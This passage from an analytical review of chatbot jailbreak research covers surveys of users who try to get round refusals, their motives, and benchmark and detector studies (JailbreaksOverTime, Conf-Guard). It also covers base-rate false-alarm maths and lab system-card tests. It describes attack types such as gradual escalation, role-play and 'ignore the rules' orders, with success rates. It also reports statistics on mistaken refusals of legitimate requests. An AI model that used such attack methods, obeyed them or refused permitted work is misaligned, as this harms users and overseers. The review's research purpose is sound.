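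The rates are more useful for comparing models, since each model received the same messages. They ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. But the gap between 68.5% in 2023 and 2.0% in 2025 does not measure progress in safety, because the two teams counted different things. The drop between the June and November versions of GPT-3.5 is better evidence that shared prompts lose their effect, since both versions received the same prompts and questions.

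### How many users try to get round a refusal

Most users never post a jailbreak, so posts can't show how common attempts are. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) contacted a nearly representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024. Of these, 36% used a chatbot at least once a week, and the paper analysed the answers of 906 of these weekly users.

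The researchers avoided the word "jailbreak" and asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task. They then asked the 351 people who said yes whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot output something it had refused at first. Of these, 231 had, about half of them more than once. This is 25.5% of the 906 users, or 27.7% of the 834 whose answers about refusals appear in the results. If the weekly users who dropped out of the survey were similar to the rest, about 9% of all UK adults had tried.

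The question covers much more than what developers usually mean by a jailbreak. Someone who reworded a harmless request after a mistaken refusal would answer yes, and so would someone who spent a week trying to get instructions for a weapon. One respondent needed a gory scene for a book they were writing with the chatbot's help, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. Grosse and Ebert did not ask what people had requested, how many messages they had sent or whether they had succeeded.

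The question also leaves out some attempts, because the survey skipped anyone who had not seen a refusal. A user who pastes in a jailbreak prompt at the start may never see one. People may also forget an attempt or prefer not to admit it.

About two thirds of the survey respondents who had met a refusal said they had tried to get around it. In the chat logs, 86% of conversations ended when the chatbot refused a risky first message. These figures can both be true because respondents reported whether they had ever tried, not how often. Someone who gave up after nine refusals and persisted after the tenth would answer yes in the survey and add nine abandoned conversations to the logs.

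Men were twice as likely as women to have tried (about 32% compared with 16%), and people who felt more confident with chatbots had also tried more often. However, neither gender nor confidence was a reliable predictor in the researchers' statistical model.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. The share of users who try to get round refusals may also have changed, because newer users may be less confident or less inclined to experiment, and chatbots now refuse different things.

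Refusals that users consider mistaken still seem to be common. In a survey of 95 people for *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), 66.3% said a model had refused a request they thought was legitimate. In the UK survey, 42% had encountered a refusal of any kind. The newer sample is too small and too different from the UK one to show that refusals have become more frequent, and its figure doesn't measure how many people tried to get round them.

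### What users want from a jailbreak

Of the 231 people in the UK survey who had tried to get round a refusal, 129 wanted to explore what the chatbot could do or where its limits were, 121 did it for fun, and 120 wanted the information. Nearly half gave more than one of these reasons.

Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed were curious or enjoyed the challenge, and typically spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Some were also worried about the harm AI could do and wanted to show that companies' safeguards were weak. Others liked the attention, and one had written a post that about 100,000 people saw. A few did it for a living.

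Some users had turned jailbreaking into a game with a fixed goal, such as getting a recipe for methamphetamine, ideas for crimes or instructions for raising the dead. The methamphetamine request could also appear on a researcher's list of harmful requests. The players mainly wanted to see whether the model would answer, but a developer who reads the conversation can't tell them apart from someone who wants the recipe, so the safeguard has to treat both the same way.

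The people Inie and colleagues interviewed are not representative of people who attempt jailbreaks. The researchers approached the most active people in online discussions and asked them to suggest others, so they mainly reached enthusiasts who were happy to share their work. Nearly all were men, and many worked in technology. All said they had no wish to do harm, but the researchers acknowledge that people are unlikely to tell an interviewer about anything illegal.

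Other users have more specific aims. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) studies Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional characters. It reports that some users wanted the characters to be more sexually explicit, so they traded tips on Reddit for getting past the filters and praised each other's results. Sexual content was also the most common kind of flagged material in the LMSYS log, but HarmBench has no separate category for it.

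*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes people who try to jailbreak social media accounts they suspect of being bots. They hope to expose the account by replying with an instruction that a person would ignore but a language model might follow. These attackers are trying to stop what they see as misuse of AI, and they can usually only use a public reply.

Researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had different reasons for attacking models. They wanted to fill gaps in technical knowledge, respond to their organisations' needs or make models safer. They also said that good tests should include realistic conversations with several turns, although most studies still use simplified single messages.

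A list like HarmBench fits the researchers' purpose, because a developer needs to know whether a model will help with a weapon even if few users ever ask, but it is a poor guide to what most users attempt. Many want a violent scene, a sexual role-play, an answer they consider harmless, or just to see what happens. The surveys and interviews can't show how many want something dangerous, since the 120 people in the UK who were looking for information did not have to say what it was.

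## Whether results on curated attacks hold for real traffic

An overall attack success rate is an average over different types of attack, so it changes when the mix of attacks changes, even if the model stays the same. If w_i is the share of attempts that use attack type i, and s_i is the success rate of that type, then

ASR = Σ w_i × s_i

The table applies this to invented numbers for a test and for the users of a chatbot.

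| Attack type | Success rate | Share of test | Share of user attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| Fictional framing | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Repeating a plain request | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| **Overall success rate** | | **40%** | **11.5%** |

In the test, the three types contribute 30, 9 and 1 percentage points. Among users, they contribute 3, 4.5 and 4.

The lower figure is an average, and it is low only because most people use a method that rarely works. It doesn't make the model safe against the few users who are determined. Someone who uses gradual escalation still succeeds 60% of the time, or 84% of the time with two independent tries. Out of 100,000 user attempts, 5,000 would use escalation and 3,000 of those would succeed.

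The mix can also change quickly. If a popular post persuaded a quarter of the people who repeat plain requests to try escalation instead, the overall rate would rise from 11.5% to 22.5% without any new attack or change to the model.

Researchers lack good numbers for either part of the formula. They don't know the shares, because searches of chat logs miss polite attacks. The success rates from tests may not apply to users, since many collections keep only scripts that worked. Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the judge and the number of attempts can be enough to reverse a ranking. PrompTrend's averages over altered prompts don't supply the missing numbers.

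The types can also be too broad. If users mostly use fictional framing to get violent scenes, while the test uses it to ask for weapon instructions, the test's success rate for "fictional framing" doesn't measure how often those users succeed. Narrower types would help, but each would have fewer examples.

### Published attacks on newer models

Success rates also go out of date. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied known single-turn attacks to eight models that anyone can download, and could not always reproduce the success rates that the attacks' inventors had reported. They suggest that the original studies often tested older, more vulnerable models, and that those studies also defined success differently and tuned some attacks to one model. The researchers did not measure how much each factor contributed.

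The benchmark has 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. The researchers sent each request to every model unaltered and inside jailbreaks, and reported results for 11 attacks. The share of unsafe replies rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% for unaltered requests to 18.65% for jailbreaks. The average increase was about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies an average of about zero for the five larger ones.

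Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to understand the altered requests, that the judge may have failed to understand the replies, or that the models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused because of them. If the models were recognising familiar wording, the protection may not last, since rewording made old shared prompts partly effective again against GPT-3.5.

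The averages also hide differences between types of attack. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the text. Real users also favour role-play, so weighting this benchmark's attacks by how often real users try them might raise the overall rate.

Reweighting by topic could have the opposite effect. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe replies on violent crime from 1.56% to 16.67%, but lowered it on sexual content from 20.31% to 17.67%. Sexual content made up most of the flagged conversations in the LMSYS log, while the benchmark weights all eleven topics equally. These topic results are rough because each rate without jailbreaks comes from only 24 requests, and the researchers chose requests that at least two models had answered unsafely in an earlier screening.

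The automated judge adds more uncertainty. On replies that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all replies, about twice the share it actually flagged under attack. The labelled replies must have been harder to judge than most, so applying these error rates to the benchmark's results would not correct them.

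### Detectors facing changing attacks

Developers also use curated attacks to train and test jailbreak detectors. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied how well a detector keeps working as attacks change. Its dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on jailbreak prompts. The researchers recovered old copies of the site and found 76 usable prompts. They had no record of how often people used each prompt, so they simulated it from the votes. For each day they drew ten prompts at random, assuming that half the users were novices and half were experienced. Novices chose a prompt with a probability proportional to its net votes, v_i, while experienced users chose based on how fast its votes were rising, dv_i/dt.

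For example, suppose one prompt has 900 net votes and is gaining none, while a newer one has 100 and is gaining ten a day. Novices would pick the newer prompt 10% of the time and experienced users would always pick it, so it would make up 55% of that day's jailbreaks.

A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers also retrained a copy every week on its own past classifications, with no new human labels. Over the whole period, this copy caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, as many as a version retrained on correct labels, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The original detector caught 95.8% at the same false-alarm rate. Retraining worked less well when the detector started with only a week of labelled data.

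These results are encouraging for familiar prompts that change slowly, but the test was easier than real use. Each of the 76 JailbreakChat prompts appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful request added each time, so much of the detector's input was repeated text. Real users also edit prompts and write their own.

The detector did much worse on new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on two types of software-generated attack that were not in its training data. Of the attacks that drew a harmful reply, it caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other.

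A different method, called active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. It starts with a prompt that has drawn a harmful reply and separates the jailbreak wording from the request. It then combines that wording with ten other harmful requests and checks whether a model answers them. The method depends on the jailbreak wording being reusable. A conversation that gradually builds up to one particular request has no such wording to extract, so the method would be hard to apply to it.

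The researchers left out multi-turn attacks, partly because single-turn datasets are easier to find and partly because sending several messages demands more of an attacker. They also dropped 1,036 role-play prompts from one sharing site because the prompts don't work with other requests. Many were long stories meant to elicit explicit content. The dataset therefore omits gradual attacks and much of the sexual role-play that users attempt.

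The harmless prompts came from WildChat, and the researchers also used them to estimate roughly how common reusable jailbreaks are in ordinary traffic. They generated a reply to each prompt with a small model, then read the roughly 1,200 prompts whose replies OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks, or about one in 365 of all the prompts. The true share is probably higher, since they did not read the prompts whose replies were not flagged.

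### When attacks and harmless chats have different sources

Nearly all the jailbreaks in that dataset came from community websites, while the harmless prompts came from a chatbot's log. A detector can score well on such data by learning to recognise the source of a prompt. The researchers also removed the harmless prompts from one of the community collections, because many were for role-play and unlike ordinary chatbot use. This left fewer examples to train the detector to tell a jailbreak from a harmless prompt written in the same style.

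The same problem affects a test of multi-turn detection in *CONF-GUARD* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026). Conf-Guard gives a conversation a safety score after each turn and stops it if the score falls too low. One of its test sets takes attacks from MHJ and harmless conversations from WildChat. MHJ has no model replies, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write them.

A detector could separate MHJ from WildChat without recognising an attack. Paid North American red teamers wrote MHJ's prompts, while users of a free chatbot wrote WildChat's. The replies may differ too. WildChat's original replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and if the researchers kept them, a detector could learn to distinguish them from Gemini's.

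One part of Conf-Guard's score measures how far a new message or reply is from the five most similar ones in a collection of harmless conversations, and counts distant text as suspicious. When the collection is WildChat, text can look suspicious just because it came from another source, so this part of the score is especially vulnerable to differences between datasets.

The difference in source can't explain all of Conf-Guard's results, however. The researchers also built test sets in which the same model wrote the user's side of both the attacks and the harmless conversations, and the score for unusual text also helped there. The table compares two of these sets with the one made from MHJ and WildChat. The middle columns give the share of attacks that got through when the detector was set to stop 5% of harmless conversations. WildGuard is an existing detector, and the last column covers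 GPT-4.1 used as a detector with its own fixed threshold.

| Who wrote the user's side | Attacks past Conf-Guard | Attacks past WildGuard | Harmless chats GPT-4.1 stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, for both groups | 3.8% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, for both groups | 10.1% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Red teamers (attacks) and WildChat users (harmless) | 19.8% | 34.9% | 12.8% |

Both detectors did worst on the human-written set, even though its attacks and harmless conversations came from different sources, which gave an extra clue. This may be partly because real users' harmless conversations are harder to recognise as harmless. GPT-4.1 stopped none of the model-written harmless conversations, which are clear questions on subjects such as travel, sport and health, but it stopped about one in eight of the WildChat ones. A false-alarm rate measured on model-written conversations can therefore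 be far lower than the rate for real users, though the human-written set is small, with 86 attacks and 86 harmless conversations.

GPT-4.1 also let through fewer of the human-written attacks (20.9%) than of the model-written ones (52.9% and 70.7%), so human-written attacks were not harder for every detector to catch. It was more likely to stop both attacks and harmless conversations when people had written them.

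Adding harmless conversations written by the same red teamers would show how much the detector relies on who wrote a conversation. If it stopped many of those too, it would be responding to the red teamers' writing rather than to their attacks.

#### What a statistical guarantee assumes

Conf-Guard is guaranteed to stop at least a chosen share γ of attacks before the user sees a harmful reply. To set the threshold, the researchers run the detector on n known attacks and choose the least strict setting that stops at least (n + 1)γ of them in time. With 168 attacks and γ at 90%, the detector must stop at least 153. The chance of stopping the next attack in time is then at least γ.

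The guarantee holds only if the next attack comes from the same process as the known ones. This would be true if a company hired red teamers at random from a fixed pool, used some of their attacks to set the threshold and then faced other attacks from the same pool. The guarantee does not cover anonymous users with different goals, or attackers who invent a new method after learning how the detector works. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold with some attack strategies and tested the detector on others, it reached its target in most but not all cases.

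The guarantee also says nothing about false alarms. A detector that stopped every conversation at once would meet it perfectly.

### Why most alarms can be false

Test sets usually contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does, which makes a detector's alarms look more reliable than they will be in use. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Of its 1,089 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 8%.

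In general, if a share π of conversations are attacks, and the detector catches a share r of attacks and wrongly flags a share f of harmless conversations, the share of alarms that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless conversations, the same detector's alarms would be right 99% of the time.

A detector from Hu and colleagues would raise mostly false alarms if jailbreaks were rare. On their test set of 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks, and 95.9% of the conversations it flagged were jailbreaks. About 5,800 of the conversations were jailbreaks, judging by the counts they give for two of the attack types, so the detector must have flagged nearly 3% of the harmless ones. If its error rates stayed the same but only one conversation in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about 3% of its alarms would be right.

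When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are correct much more than catching the last few attacks does. In the invented example, cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share from 8% to 47%, while catching every attack would raise it only to 9%.

An alarm that is right 8% of the time can still be useful. About one in 12 flagged conversations is an attack, compared with one in 1,000 overall, and a slower, more careful check can then examine the flagged ones. Anthropic's two-stage filter works this way. But a company that banned users after a single alarm would mostly ban innocent people.

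### How laboratories test multi-turn misuse

AI companies can see their own traffic, so they could in principle compare tests with real use. They describe their safety tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests that together use both artificial attacks and material from real conversations.

One of these uses a fixed set of attack prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data for Astra, so the test covers more than the attacks Astra was trained on.

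Astra refused more of these prompts than its predecessors, but the comparison favours it because the prompts were designed to beat those earlier models. OpenAI says the earlier models' lower scores were expected and are "not representative of performance on real production traffic". Using a new attacker for half the prompts doesn't remove Astra's advantage, since that attacker also targeted older models.

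OpenAI's multi-turn test uses adaptive attackers. The score is how often the model gives no unsafe help in any of N attempts, or one minus ASR@N, and OpenAI reports it as N increases. Astra again did better than earlier models. This is stronger evidence of progress than the results on fixed prompts, because the attackers could adapt to Astra and were quite different from those used in its training.

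Another set, which OpenAI calls Production Benchmarks, contains conversations representative of difficult cases from real use. These are probably closer to what users write than anything in a public collection, but OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly. The error rates are therefore much higher than in average traffic, as OpenAI points out. A new model may also look better than the old ones partly because of this selection.

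OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without ChatGPT's filters, which it says make jailbreaks much harder. ChatGPT users therefore face stronger defences than the scores reflect.

Anthropic's results also depend on the product. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests but gave undesirable replies to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved the handling of harmful requests in both kinds of test. Claude Opus 5 also handled them better with those instructions than when developers' programs used the model without them. A success rate for "Claude" may therefore be wrong for people who use the website and about right for people who use the same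 model through another company's app.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of problems with AI evaluation, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat a system card as good evidence of how a company says it tested a model, but not as independent evidence that the model is safer than others. Companies use different attackers, attempt budgets and judges, so readers can't rank OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by comparing their system cards.

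None of these tests estimates how often jailbreaks succeed in live use. OpenAI says it keeps monitoring the categories in its Production Benchmarks after launch, but a company can't get a reliable success rate by counting what its monitors catch, because the count misses attacks that get past both the model and the monitor. To estimate how many it misses, people would have to read a random sample of conversations, and the sample would have to be very large if successful attacks are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a successful attack, they would need to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

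### The worst case and the typical case

The best argument for curated attacks is that they don't need to resemble typical use. A lock that stops most passers-by is of little use if any burglar can open it, and a chatbot that refuses thousands of clumsy requests may still help one capable criminal. The damage also differs greatly between attacks. If h_i is the average harm from a successful attack of type i, then the expected harm per attempt is

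Σ w_i × s_i × h_i

In the invented example, escalation makes up 5% of user attempts and about a quarter of the successes. If each successful escalation did 100 times as much harm as any other successful attempt, escalation would account for about 97% of the harm. A developer who looked only at the overall success rate of 11.5% would miss the source of almost all the harm.

Even a high success rate in a test can understate the worst case. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that researchers often report the success rate of an attack's best version, although other versions may work on different requests. Suppose one version succeeds on 60 of 100 harmful requests and another succeeds on 40, including 25 on which the first failed. An attacker who tries both can succeed on 85. A developer who fixed only the weakness behind the best version would leave many of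 those 85 open to attack. The paper found this pattern in two families of attack, one that repeatedly rewords a request and one that teaches the model a code.

The reply is that even a worst-case attack must be one that somebody would attempt. Piet and colleagues therefore leave out software-optimised attacks, which are costly, need expertise and are less common than prompts that people write. Protecting against unlikely attacks can also make a chatbot worse for everyone else, as Anthropic's overly strict early filters would have done.

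This reply is convincing against tests that don't resemble real attacks, such as a script in which the user thanks the model for instructions it has just refused to give. It is weaker against attacks that are merely difficult, because an expert can turn one into a tool or a prompt that anyone can copy. DAN, for example, spread to many people who could not have written it. An attack's absence from last year's logs is therefore poor evidence that nobody will use it next year, especially if the possible harm is large enough to justify the effort.

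How hard a person would plausibly try depends on what they want. Someone who wants an explicit story may try twice and switch to another chatbot, while someone who wants help with a weapon may keep going for weeks. Reporting results for a range of attempt budgets, as OpenAI does, covers both, but it doesn't show how many users of each kind there are.
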